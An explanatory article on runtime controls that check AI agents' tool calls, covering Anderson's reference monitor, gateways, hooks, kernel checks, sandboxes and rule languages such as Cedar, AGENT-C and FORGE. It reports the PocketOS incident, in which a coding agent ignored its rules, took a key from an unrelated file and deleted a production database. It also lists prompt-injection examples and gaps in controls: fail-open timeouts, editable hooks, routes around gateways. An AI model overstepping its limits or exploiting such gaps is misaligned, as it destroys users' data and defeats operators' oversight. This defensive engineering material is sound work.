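# Runtime behavioural controls for AI agents: how they are built, standardised and sourced

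## What is a runtime behavioural control?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model that works towards a goal by taking actions through software tools, often over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, query databases and manage cloud servers. A runtime behavioural control is a mechanism outside the model that checks those actions as they occur and can stop or change them before they take effect. "Runtime" means while the agent is working, rather than during training or a later audit of its records. The idea comes from computer security and is more than fifty years old, but most of the specifications and products that apply it to agents date from 2026.

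### How an agent acts

Most agents run on a language model, which only produces text. To do anything else, the model needs surrounding software, which developers call a framework or an orchestration layer. The model and this software work in a loop. The software first assembles all the text the model will read at this step, called the context, which consists of the standing instructions, the user's request, and a record of what the agent has done and found so far. The model reads the context and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside operation. The software runs the operation, using whatever passwords or keys it holds, and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and proposes the next step.

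*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for such controls, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise third-quarter sales and email the report to the leadership team. The agent calls a database tool to fetch the figures, then an email tool to send the report. Errico distinguishes each call's output, which goes back to the model, from its effect, which is the change in the outside world. The email tool may output only the word "sent", but its effect is a message in somebody's inbox that nobody can take back.

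The context in this loop mixes instructions from the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to use) with text from documents, web pages and incoming mail, some of which strangers wrote. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a document that an agent will read, which security researchers call prompt injection. Errico describes a PDF with hidden text that tells the agent to send its summary, including personal data, to an outside address. Errico treats the model and the software around it as potentially compromised, because the model may follow such text and can produce different outputs from the same input. On this view, a control should judge the requested action itself, whatever reasoning led to it.

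### The parts of a control

A control has a policy, which is a set of machine-readable rules, and a policy engine, which is the software that evaluates them. It also has an enforcement point, where the system holds an action until the engine returns a decision.

Suppose an agent asks to send an email. The enforcement point holds the request and passes a description of it to the policy engine. In Errico's notation, the description is a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts): the tool, the operation, its parameters (here the recipient and the text), the identities on whose behalf the agent acts, the context built up during the session, and the time. A policy maps an action and its session context to one of five verdicts: allow the action, deny it, modify it, ask a person to approve it ("step-up"), or defer it until more information arrives. The enforcement point then carries out the verdict.

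Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (version 0.3.1-beta) divides the verdicts a little differently, into allow, warn, deny and escalate, with the removal of sensitive text as an additional effect. It lists eight places in the loop where a check can happen.

A policy engine is one part of a runtime behavioural control. It only returns a decision, so if the surrounding software ignores a "deny", the action goes ahead. General-purpose engines such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar have existed for years, and Microsoft describes them as mature and expressive, but they do not specify when in an agent's work to consult them, what information to collect first, or how to enforce the decision.

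### The reference monitor

In 1972 James P. Anderson's firm and a panel of computer-security specialists reported to the United States Air Force on a problem with shared computers. People with different security clearances needed to use the same machine, but existing defences mostly kept outsiders out and did little against a malicious user who already had legitimate access. The report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is a matrix, with users and programs as rows, the things they might reach as columns, and permitted operations such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

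The report set three requirements for any working version. The checker must be protected from tampering, programs must go through it every time, and it must be small enough for analysts to examine and test completely, since otherwise they cannot know that it works in all cases. Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran in a mode that suspended this check, even while it was doing work for a user. Counting the whole operating system as the checker would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

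An agent resembles Anderson's malicious user in that it is already inside the system with valid credentials and can do harm by using them. The three requirements apply to agents fairly directly. An agent can tamper with a control if it can edit its own policy file, and can avoid one if it can reach a database by a second route. The third requirement rules out relying on the model to check itself, because nobody can test a large language model exhaustively. It also counts against large controls and those that rely on another AI model's judgement.

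### Why separate permissions do not settle the matter

Take a customer-service agent at a retailer. The retailer lets it read customer records, since it can hardly deal with a complaint about an order without looking the order up. The retailer also lets it send email to colleagues, customers and suppliers. One rule cuts across both permissions: the agent must not send customer data outside the firm. (A real retailer would probably make an exception for sending customers their own details. The example does without it.)

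Now suppose the agent looks up a customer's address and then emails a courier company. It is allowed to read the record, and it is allowed to email the courier to ask about collection times. But the email breaks the rule if it contains the address, and tracing the address to its source requires knowing what the agent read earlier. A matrix like Anderson's would have one cell for reading records and another for sending email, both marked as permitted, but no cell for reading data and then emailing it.

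Errico calls this compositional risk and gives nearly the same example, in which an agent asked to summarise sales for the firm's leadership queries the customer table and then emails an outside partner. Errico's sample rule denies any email to an outside address once the session has accessed personal data. That rule would stop the leak, but it would also stop the harmless question about collection times if the agent had already opened a customer record, so such rules need to be worded with some care.

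### What other measures can and cannot stop

Firms already have several useful ways to restrain an agent, of which access permissions are the firmest. If the retailer's agent has no credentials for the email system, no injected instruction can make it send an email through that system. If its account can only write to colleagues, the leak to the courier cannot happen that way, but the agent can no longer write to couriers at all. Microsoft gives the example of a key for Slack, the workplace messaging service. The key is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document, even though its permissions have not changed. Permissions also fail when firms grant too many of them, which is common; Errico mentions a calendar tool with full administrative access to a company's workspace. A runtime control does not make up for excessive permissions,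 because a single wrong verdict can then do a great deal of damage.

Text filters examine a model's inputs and outputs, and can catch card numbers, abusive language or familiar attack phrasings. But Microsoft points out that a filter often receives only the text, without the name of the tool about to run or the session history. Such a filter can't distinguish an email that gives a customer's address to the warehouse from one that gives it to a stranger. Filters are more useful as a source of evidence for a control. In Microsoft's specification, the policy engine receives their findings along with the recipient and the rest of the context.

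Training changes the model itself. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and follow their instructions, which can help in situations that no rule-writer foresaw. Training makes bad actions less likely but does not rule any of them out, and inspecting the model's code or testing it beforehand will not show how it will respond to every new input. General training also does not teach a model which addresses a particular retailer counts as internal.

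That kind of local detail usually goes into the prompt. A deployer can write "never send customer data outside the firm" in the standing instructions in a minute, and a capable model will often comply. But the model reads that instruction in the same stream of text as everything else, including text from an attacker. The surrounding software will run a tool call whether or not it follows the instruction.

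### The PocketOS deletion

An instruction can fail without an attacker. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software for testing changes before release. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a deletion command. The volume, which held the live database, was deleted in nine seconds.

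Crane then asked the agent to explain. It recited its instructions, including an emphatic order never to guess, and wrote that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. The agent more clearly broke the order not to guess, because git is a tool for managing versions of code and the wording of the git rule does not strictly cover a database, though its purpose plainly does.

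ServiceNow, which sells agent controls, published an interview, *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, in which Crane showed the rules file and the session log on screen. The evidence that the instructions existed therefore does not depend on the agent's word. The interview also includes a warning that an explanation an agent writes afterwards may have no causal connection with what it did. The episode is good evidence that an agent can have a rule, reproduce it on request and still break it, but poor evidence of why the agent broke it.

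Railway confirmed the main facts and disputed others. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the company, Abdelwahab agreed that the agent had found the key on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. Crane had written that every Railway key carried full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower keys existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but conceded that the process for creating keys did not make the choice obvious. Crane's first post also described three months of data as gone, which is out of date. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*).

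A key limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion. Whether a runtime control would have done so depends on Anderson's second requirement, that every action go through the check. Railway offers predefined tools for agents, but this agent sent the command directly to an older part of Railway's programming interface instead. A control that checked only the use of those tools would have missed the command, but one that checked every command before it ran could have stopped it if its policy covered deletions.

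### Recording an action and preventing it

The remaining measure, logs, lets a firm reconstruct what happened and provides better evidence than an agent's own account. But logs describe actions that have already taken effect. Errico notes that security monitoring systems can trigger a response to what they detect, so a firm might cut off the retailer's agent after its first bad email has been sent and prevent a second.

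The delay matters less where someone can undo the action. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its API so that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Someone who sees the deletion in a log within that time can still restore the database. The delay matters more when an agent emails customer data to a stranger, because no one can reliably get the data back.

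Vendors sell products for all of these jobs as "AI governance", so the name does not tell a buyer which job a product does. A tool that documents might store the retailer's written rule about customer data, the list of agents it covers and the name of the manager responsible. A tool that observes might raise an alert when an agent emails an address outside the firm. Only a tool that enforces holds the email until there is a verdict and blocks it if the verdict is "deny". To tell them apart, a buyer can ask what happens to a forbidden action between the agent's request and its effect. If the action goes ahead and the product records it, the product is a monitor, even if the record is detailed.

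## Where in an agent's operation can a control act?

A control has to intercept an action between the agent's request and its effect. Errico's AARM paper (February 2026) describes four places where this can happen: a gateway between the agent and its tools, code inside the agent's own software, the kernel of the operating system, and a hook on the servers of a vendor that hosts the agent. The place determines what information the control receives and which ways of bypassing it remain. A deployer often has little choice, because each place requires control over a different part of the system.

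### A gateway between the agent and its tools

A gateway is a server that sits between an agent and its tools. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing tools and requesting operations from them. To add a gateway, the deployer changes the tools' address in the agent's settings and can leave the rest of the agent as it is. Calls then go to the gateway, which checks each one and forwards it if the policy allows. Because the protocol describes each tool and its parameters, the gateway can identify a request to send an email and check its recipient and body.

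In the earlier example of the retailer whose agent must not send customer data outside the firm, both the customer database and the email tool could be behind a gateway. When the agent looks up a customer, the gateway returns the record and marks the session as containing personal data. When the agent then tries to email the courier company, the gateway can compare the message with the record and block the email if it contains the customer's address. It would still forward an email that only asked about collection times.

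This only works for calls that use the gateway. Errico lists the routes it does not cover, including direct web requests, raw database connections, local files and shell commands (text commands to the operating system). If the retailer's agent can run a script, the script could contact the mail service directly. The PocketOS agent's deletion command took such a route. A firm can close these routes by configuring its network so that only the gateway can reach the tools. Errico's high rating for gateways assumes that the firm has done this.

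A gateway also doesn't receive the user's original request or the model's reasoning unless the agent's software passes them on. The retailer's rule about customer data can be enforced without them, but a rule such as "delete records only if the user asked for it" depends on the user's request. For such rules, Errico recommends sending the request to the gateway when the session starts.

Tool calls fail if the gateway crashes, so the gateway is fail-closed by design. But a gateway that uses a policy engine on another machine still needs a setting for how to handle calls when that engine does not respond.

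### Code inside the agent's own software

Developers who control an agent's code can add the check as a function that runs before each tool does. The usual frameworks support this. The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, includes a function that inspects each request to write or edit a file and denies it if the file is called ".env", a common name for files of passwords and keys.

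Code in this position has access to more information than a check anywhere else: the user's request, the whole conversation, the agent's memory and, in some frameworks, its reasoning. In the retailer's case, it could establish that an employee had only asked when the courier would collect, so the message did not need to include the customer's address. It can also check shell commands, database connections and web requests, which an MCP gateway misses.

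However, developers must attach the check to every tool. If someone adds a second email tool and forgets the check, the agent can send email through that tool unchecked. Errico rates this placement only "medium" for resistance to bypass and notes that the team has to keep the code working as the framework changes. The deployer can choose what happens when the check fails, and Errico recommends blocking.

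Under AARM's own threat model, the agent's software may be compromised, yet AARM allows the control to run inside it. This is defensible if an attacker can only influence the text that the model reads, because prompt injection can change the model's requests but does not by itself rewrite the function that checks them. It is much harder to defend if the agent can run arbitrary commands or edit its own source files.

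### The operating system kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls files, memory and network connections. To open a file or a connection, a program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. On Linux, administrators can use eBPF and Linux Security Modules to inspect these requests inside the kernel and refuse them. These controls require no changes to the agent's code, and they apply whether the agent uses an approved tool, a script or a program that nobody anticipated. Errico rates this placement the hardest of the four to bypass, since an agent would have to break the kernel or run outside the monitored machine.

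System calls retain little of the action's meaning. When the retailer's agent emails the courier, its process makes one system call to connect to the mail service and another to write bytes to that connection. Neither call has a field for the recipient or the message. Both are in the bytes, which the program has normally encrypted before the kernel receives them. A harmless question about collection times produces the same two calls with different encrypted bytes, and so does an email to a colleague if the same service delivers it. So a kernel check can block all mail or none, but it can't apply the retailer's rule.

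AARM states that kernel checks alone cannot conform to it, because the specification requires a control to judge some actions by what the user asked for and what the agent did earlier, and system calls don't include that information. Kernel checks are still well suited to unconditional prohibitions, such as blocking a known malicious address or protecting a particular file. Errico recommends them as a backstop behind one of the other placements.

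Software can recover some of the lost meaning. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that first runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its system calls and holds its outgoing requests at a local proxy. The monitor translates this record into a small set of actions, such as "copy" and "upload", and makes the changes permanent only if the policy permits them. In the paper's example, a company's inventory file is sensitive and a status report is public, so the agent may upload the report. If the agent then copies the inventory into the report, Tether blocks the same upload command because the "sensitive" label has moved with the data.

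System calls do not show exactly which data went where, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This causes some false alarms. Sistla and colleagues report that, on two sets of coding tasks, Tether stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. That scope excludes database queries, which Tether can block but cannot trace in detail. The retailer's leak starts with a database query, so the method would help more if the customer records were ordinary files.

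### A hook on the vendor's servers

When a company uses an agent as an online service, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, the vendor runs the model, the surrounding software and the machines, so the customer cannot reroute the traffic, edit the code or load anything into the kernel. The customer can check tool calls only if the vendor's software pauses before each one, sends a description of it to a policy service the customer chooses, and waits for the decision.

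How well this works depends on what the vendor includes in the description. The retailer's policy service can catch the leak if the description includes the database result and the text of the email. If it includes only the tool's name and the recipient, the service must either block every email to couriers or let them all through.

The table compares the four placements. The ratings for bypass are the paper's judgements and do not come from measurements.

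| | Gateway | Code in the agent | Kernel | Vendor hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer must control | The network | The agent's code | The host machine | Only the policy |
| Information available | Tool, parameters and results | The same, plus the user's request, history and memory | System calls | Whatever the vendor sends |
| Covers | Tools behind the gateway | Tools that developers have connected to the check | Files, connections and programs on the machine | Calls for which the vendor runs the hook |
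| Misses | Scripts and direct connections, unless the network blocks them | Forgotten and newly added tools | Purpose, encrypted content, earlier steps | Any call the vendor leaves out |
| To install it | Change the tools' address | Change and maintain the code | Load checks on the host | Connect a policy service |
| Resistance to bypass, as Errico rates it | High | Medium | Very high | Depends on the vendor |
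| If the control fails | Calls fail | Deployer chooses | Paper gives no rule | Customer should be able to choose blocking |
| Customer's address in an email to the courier | Can block it | Can block it, and compare it with the user's request | Can only block all mail | Can block it if the vendor sends enough |

No control point is best in every row of the table, and a deployer that runs its own agents can combine several. Errico suggests that such a firm use code in the agent for context, a gateway for tools that use a standard protocol, and kernel checks for actions that get past both.

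### Hooks in coding agents

The makers of coding agents already offer hooks, which combine two of these placements. The maker builds a pause into its own software, and the customer writes the check that runs during that pause, usually as a short script on the developer's computer.

According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, Claude Code can run a script called a PreToolUse hook after the model writes a tool call and before the software carries it out. The script receives the tool's name and inputs. It can allow the call, deny it, ask the user or rewrite the input. In automated runs it can also defer the call, so that another program can collect an answer and resume the session later. If several hooks return different decisions, a denial overrides the others.

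Cursor's *Hooks* (documentation of September 2026) describes a general hook for all tools and narrower ones for shell commands, MCP tools and file reads. One example checks any shell command that contains "curl" or "wget", two programs that send network requests. This can catch requests that an MCP gateway misses, but matching text is a weak test because a Python script can send the same request without either word. GitHub says a similar hook for its Copilot coding agent can allow, deny or modify a call.

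The three products respond differently when the checking script crashes. GitHub Copilot blocks the call, while Claude Code and Cursor let it proceed by default, although some Windows set-ups of Claude Code block it. If the script times out, all three let the call proceed by default. In Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, the call then still goes through the product's ordinary permission checks, which may stop it or ask the user. Customers can choose to block the call instead with the "failClosed" setting in Cursor or, from version 2.1.295, the "onFailure" setting in Claude Code. GitHub has no equivalent setting for timeouts, even when an administrator installed the hook.

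These defaults make mistakes easy. Programs conventionally exit with code 1 to report failure, but Claude Code blocks only on code 2 and normally ignores code 1. If a file path is mistyped, the check never runs and the command goes ahead with a notice on the screen. Anthropic documents both behaviours and advises customers to enforce hard prohibitions through Claude Code's separate permission system, because the filter that decides which shell commands trigger a hook is only "best-effort".

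A hook can also miss information that reaches the model without a tool call. When a user mentions a file with the @ sign in Claude Code, the software normally inserts the file's contents into the prompt, and PreToolUse does not run. A policy that depends on what the agent has read would then rely on an incomplete record. Administrators can turn this insertion off or block particular files.

A fail-closed setting helps only if the software tries to run the hook. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a Cursor user reported that an August 2026 version of Cursor's command-line program ignored the user's hooks on Windows. The hooks were set to fail closed, but the agent still read files that the hooks should have protected. A November post on Cursor's forum describes the opposite fault, in which a fail-closed hook could not start and so blocked shell commands. These individual reports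 don't show how common such faults are, but they are a good reason to test a hook with a forbidden action after every update.

Developers, and often the agent, can edit a hook stored in an ordinary project file, which makes it harder to meet Anderson's 1972 requirement of protection from tampering. All three makers let administrators install hooks separately from the project's files. GitHub requires the administrator account to own the administrators' hook files on macOS and Linux, and in Claude Code a user's settings cannot switch off the administrator's hooks.

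### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment that limits what the agent and every program it starts can reach, rather than judging tool calls one at a time. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, combines kernel restrictions with a checkpoint for network traffic. The Linux feature Landlock confines the agent to listed directories, and another, seccomp, blocks dangerous system calls. The agent also runs without administrator rights.

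According to NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces default-deny networking* (2026), every outgoing network connection goes through a proxy, which checks it with a policy engine and refuses it unless a rule allows it. The rules specify which programs may reach which destinations, so a deployer can let one program contact a service while blocking others.

According to NVIDIA, nobody, including the user and the agent, can change the file and process rules while the sandbox is running. Changing them requires destroying the sandbox and creating a new one. An operator can, however, update the network rules or approve a new destination during a session. This is convenient when an agent unexpectedly needs a website, but the deployer must also protect the update mechanism.

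A sandbox could have helped PocketOS. If the agent had been unable to read the unrelated file, it would not have found the key, and if Railway had not been an approved destination, the deletion command would not have left the machine. The retailer's problem is harder for a sandbox to prevent, because the sandbox may not take account of what the agent did before. Sistla and colleagues describe OpenShell as a "stateless" list of permissions, whose decisions do not depend on the agent's earlier actions. If the mail service is on the list, the agent can send the email with the customer's address.

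### What a vendor of hosted agents should provide

A customer of a hosted agent cannot use gateways, code changes or sandboxes to control it, so AARM lists five things the vendor should provide.

The first is a hook that runs before any tool has an effect. The vendor's software must wait for the customer's verdict, so a hook that sends a notification and carries on does not count. The vendor must also carry out that verdict, including changes to the parameters and holds for approval or more information. The context it supplies must include at least the tool, the operation, the parameters, the user's identity and a session identifier. Customers must be able to obtain records of the actions for their own audits and have actions blocked when their policy service is slow or unavailable.

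Errico argues that this requires little new. Vendors already let customers extend an agent with tools, and could use the same connection for rules that restrict it. Apple and Google set a precedent by letting employers install profiles that limit what a work phone can do. But vendors have little reason to build such hooks until customers demand them, and customers find it hard to demand something that no standard defines. AARM is meant to supply the definition, but it does not yet specify the message format between vendor and policy service.

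Even if a vendor did all five, the customer would still have to take a lot on trust, because the vendor's software would determine when to consult the policy the customer wrote. If the vendor forgot to add the hook to one kind of tool, the customer's policy service would never be notified of calls to that kind of tool.

### What Microsoft Copilot Studio offers

Copilot Studio is a Microsoft service that companies use to build their own agents. Its "external threat detection" feature is close to what AARM describes. Before each tool use, an agent sends a request to a web service the customer chooses, which may be Microsoft Defender, another company's product or the customer's own software. Microsoft labels the feature a preview that is not meant for production use. It does not work for "classic" agents, an older type on the same platform.

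According to Microsoft's guide for developers, the context includes the user's message, recent chat history, outputs of earlier tools, the proposed inputs, the identities of the agent and user, and the agent's stated reason for choosing the tool. In the guide's example, a user asks the agent to email a customer called John Doe. The agent finds the right address but also adds "hacker@evil.com" as a hidden recipient. The policy service receives both addresses, refuses the call and gives the hidden recipient as the reason.

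The retailer could use the same information to catch its leak. The policy service would receive the customer record as the output of an earlier tool and the text of the email as a proposed input. The drawback is that the service receives a lot of sensitive material, and Microsoft warns that an outside provider may store it in another region.

The service offers far fewer verdicts than AARM. It can only allow or block the whole call, so it cannot remove the hidden recipient and let the rest of the email go. As a result, a customer who sets a rule to transform text, for instance to remove a card number, could easily miss that CrowdStrike's security product only reports the problem and lets the call through unchanged. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, a guide to connecting the product, describes this behaviour.

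The service has no verdict for holding a call until a person approves it, and it must answer within one second, which is too short for a person to decide. Most automatic checks fit within that limit. Errico estimates that a simple rule takes less than a millisecond, and that using a model to compare an action with the user's request adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

If the policy service does not answer within one second, the agent continues by default. An attacker who can overload the service therefore does not need to deceive it. Administrators can choose to block instead. Microsoft describes this setting as covering both errors and late answers, and CrowdStrike also describes it as covering late answers. However, a note on the same Microsoft page and the developer guide both state, without qualification, that the agent runs the tool when no answer arrives in time. These statements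 probably describe the default, but a deployer that relies on blocking should test it by deliberately delaying its service's answer.

Records are the weakest match. The customer's service can log every request it receives and every verdict it returns. But the interface calls the service only before a tool runs, so the service receives that tool's result only if the agent later requests another tool. The log would therefore lack the result of a session's last action, which might be the email itself.

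### Coding agents in the vendor's cloud

Coding agents can also run on the vendor's machines, where their hooks work differently. GitHub's cloud agent starts each job in a temporary sandbox and destroys the sandbox afterwards. Its hook still runs before each tool, but the message it sends contains only a session identifier, the time, the working directory, the tool's name and its inputs. The message omits the user's identity, which AARM requires, but a script can find the original request, which GitHub stores separately in the sandbox.

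Nobody is present to answer questions during these jobs, so the software treats a verdict of "ask" as "deny". If the script times out, the call goes on to the ordinary permission checks, which approve it because GitHub has granted all tool permissions in advance. A timeout is therefore more serious here than on a developer's own computer. The script's author can prevent the call from going through by giving the script a shorter deadline of its own and making it exit with an error when that deadline passes, because GitHub blocks a call when the script fails.

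The administrator's protected hooks do not work in GitHub's cloud agent. By default, the agent loads hooks only from the code repository it is working on, so anyone who can change the repository can change those hooks. Log files disappear with the sandbox, so a customer who wants to keep records has to send them to an outside server. An administrator must first open the sandbox's firewall to that server.

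Cursor's cloud agents run hooks from a central dashboard for customers on its enterprise plan. But the agents sometimes start in a read-only environment, and hooks do not run during those first turns. This gap matters for a rule like the retailer's, because an agent that cannot yet change files could still read sensitive data and send it out later, when the check has no record of the reading.

### When the vendor offers no hook

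A customer whose vendor offers no usable hook still controls its own systems. Errico suggests moving the check to the tools the customer provides to the agent. The retailer could have its mail server refuse any message from the agent's account that contains an address from the customer table. The server would have no access to the user's request, and it would have no effect on the vendor's tools. If the hosted agent sends email through the vendor's service, the message to the courier never reaches the retailer's server.

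## How are the rules written and decided?

A policy engine can evaluate only the facts it receives. Rule languages differ mainly in how much of an agent's history a rule can refer to. The retailer's rule that the agent must not send customer data outside the firm is a useful test of these languages because it is short in English but hard to state exactly.

### Rules on a single call

The simplest rules apply to each tool call on its own. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, created the open-source language Cedar for rules of this kind. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a rule has an effect ("permit" or "forbid"), a scope (who is acting, which action they request and on which resource) and conditions, which follow the word "when" or "unless". One AWS example permits the user "refund-agent" to process a refund when the amount is below $500. AWS made such rules generally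 available in March 2026 on AgentCore, its platform for running agents, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway applies them to each tool call.

With the names shortened, the retailer's rule might look like this in Cedar:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
unless { context.input.to like "*@retailer.example" };
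```

The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule blocks every email to an address outside the retailer. It prevents the leak to the courier company but also blocks the harmless question about collection times.

A more precise rule would examine the message. Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, can search text for a pattern, so a British retailer might write:

```
deny if {
    input.tool == "send_email"
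    not endswith(input.to, "@retailer.example")
    regex.match(postcode_pattern, input.body)
}
```

All three conditions must hold, so this rule blocks an outside email only if it contains text formatted like a postcode. The question about collection times now goes through. But the rule also blocks an email that gives the postcode of the retailer's own warehouse, and it misses one that gives a customer's name and telephone number.

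Neither rule can compare the email with the customer's record, because the agent read that record in an earlier call. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes Cedar as "stateless by design", which means that the engine keeps no memory of earlier requests. Other software can add the missing information to each request as a field, such as "customer record read: yes", which a Cedar or Rego rule can then test. Errico accepts both engines for AARM if they evaluate an action together with its session context. The software that fills in the field then has to do the difficult work. Without that software, even simple limits are easy to get round. For example, the $500 rule permits ten refunds of $499.

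### Rules on the order of events

Many company rules specify the order of actions, such as "no refund before the customer has confirmed their identity". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGENT-C, a language for such rules. Its most useful form is Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂), which holds if, whenever the agent calls tool P while condition φ₁ is true, it has already called tool Q at a time when condition φ₂ was true.

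Much of a rule's protection comes from its conditions. In one simulated case, a customer called Sofia Li asks to return a camera, and an agent with a model-based guardrail opens her order without first checking who she is. The AGENT-C rule lets the agent open an order only if it has already found the user by email address and the order belongs to that user. Without the second condition, a thief could identify himself truthfully and then open somebody else's order.

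Some conditions depend on facts that are not in the agent's history. The same simulated shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions and still tried to send a credit-card refund to the customer's PayPal account. AGENT-C checks such a rule by looking up the original payment method in the shop's records, using read-only functions written by the tools' developers.

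AGENT-C rules can also require future actions. For example, After(open, close) requires the agent to close every file it opens. Opening a file does not break this rule, because the agent may close the file later. AGENT-C therefore rejects a call only if no continuation of the session could satisfy all the rules. It checks this with a solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of logical formulas true. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, AGENT-C ends the session with an error.

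*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a language whose rules refer only to the past. The language has three operators. PREVIOUS means that something was true at the last relevant event, ONCE means that a matching event happened at some earlier point, and SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since an earlier event. A rule's author can limit each operator to a period of time, a conversation or a resource. For example, if PREVIOUS is limited to a particular order, it refers to the last time the agent looked at that order, even if the agent has opened five others since.

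LeanGuard also guards against missing data in rules that contain the word "not". Suppose a rule permits an email if the message is not marked as containing customer data. If the mark is missing because the marking software crashed, a simple evaluator may treat the message as "not marked" and allow the email. LeanGuard treats missing or malformed data as an error and denies the call. Sankar and colleagues wrote LeanGuard's evaluator in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that its verdicts always match a separate definition of what the rules mean.

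The retailer's rule in this style would forbid an email to an outside address if ONCE the agent has read a customer record in the same conversation. In AGENT-C, a developer could write it as the negation of a sequence:

not Seq(look_up_customer(id = c), True, send_email(to = r), outside(r))

Both versions catch the leak whatever the wording of the email. But they also block the question about collection times if the agent has already opened a record, which was the weakness of Errico's sample rule. A rule limited to one conversation misses a leak in two stages, where the agent saves the address to a shared file in one conversation and emails it in another. Extending the rule to every conversation would not help much, because some agent in the firm will always have read a customer record.

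Commercial products have started to support rules of this kind. Dogwood, a language that AWS released in August 2026, adds conditions on history to Cedar, and every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. One example from AWS permits a transfer only if the agent has looked up the receiving account's balance within the past hour. In AgentCore, these conditions cover a single session, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. For firms that want to run Dogwood themselves, InfoQ (2026) reported that the published interpreter is for exploring and testing the language, and that a real deployment needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage of the history.

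In *Sapien* (2026), policies instead describe the sequences of calls that an agent may make. The engine permits a call only if the calls so far, followed by the new one, form the beginning of a permitted sequence. This suits a fixed procedure such as a refund. For less predictable work, a policy writer can leave placeholders, which expand into generated sub-policies while the agent runs.

### Rules on where data came from

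*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORGE, a control that records influence between events directly, because the order of two events does not show whether one influenced the other. FORGE keeps an event graph in which each message, tool call and tool result is a point. An arrow runs from one event to a later one if the first may have influenced the second. A tool's result depends on the call that requested it, and a message from the model depends on every message in the history the model received.

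FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language from database research. A Datalog program starts with a list of facts and applies rules of the form "the left side is true if everything on the right side is true" until no new facts appear. With a finite list of facts, the basic language always reaches an answer. Palumbo and colleagues use this policy to stop an attacker from extracting secrets through a planted instruction:

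```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
Deny(x)      :- ExternalSend(x), HasSecret(x), Tainted(x).
```

The first line labels an event tainted if it is untrusted input. The second labels an event tainted if it depends on a tainted event. This rule is recursive, so it applies to its own results and passes the label along a chain of dependent events of any length. The next two lines do the same for secrets. The last line denies any message that has both labels and is addressed to an outsider.

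In one example, an agent is asked to summarise a vendor's document that contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker.

| Event | What happens | Tainted | HasSecret |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | The user asks for a summary | No | No |
| v2 | The agent requests the vendor's document | No | No |
| v3 | The file system returns the document | Yes, as untrusted input | No |
| v4 | The agent requests an internal file | Yes, from v3 | No |
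| v5 | The file system returns the internal file | Yes, from v4 | Yes, as sensitive input |
| v6 | The agent tries to email an outsider | Yes, from v3 | Yes, from v5 |

When the agent attempts v6, FORGE holds the email and evaluates the rules in rounds. The first round uses the labels on the two files to derive Tainted(v3) and HasSecret(v5). In the second round, v4 and v6 become tainted because they depend on v3, and v6 acquires HasSecret because it also depends on v5. In the third round, v5 becomes tainted through v4, and FORGE derives Deny(v6) because v6 is an external send with both labels, which meets all three conditions of the last rule. A fourth round adds nothing, and FORGE blocks the email. The agent could read both files because the policy restricts only the sending.

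The retailer's rule is stricter because it forbids the leak even when no attacker is involved. Its author would label customer records as sensitive input and remove "Tainted" from the last line. The rule would then catch some leaks that the rule on the order of actions misses. For example, if one agent reads a record and passes a summary to a second agent, the summary keeps the label, so the second agent can't send it to the courier even though that agent never opened a record. If the second agent receives nothing that depends on the record, the rule lets it ask the courier about collection times.

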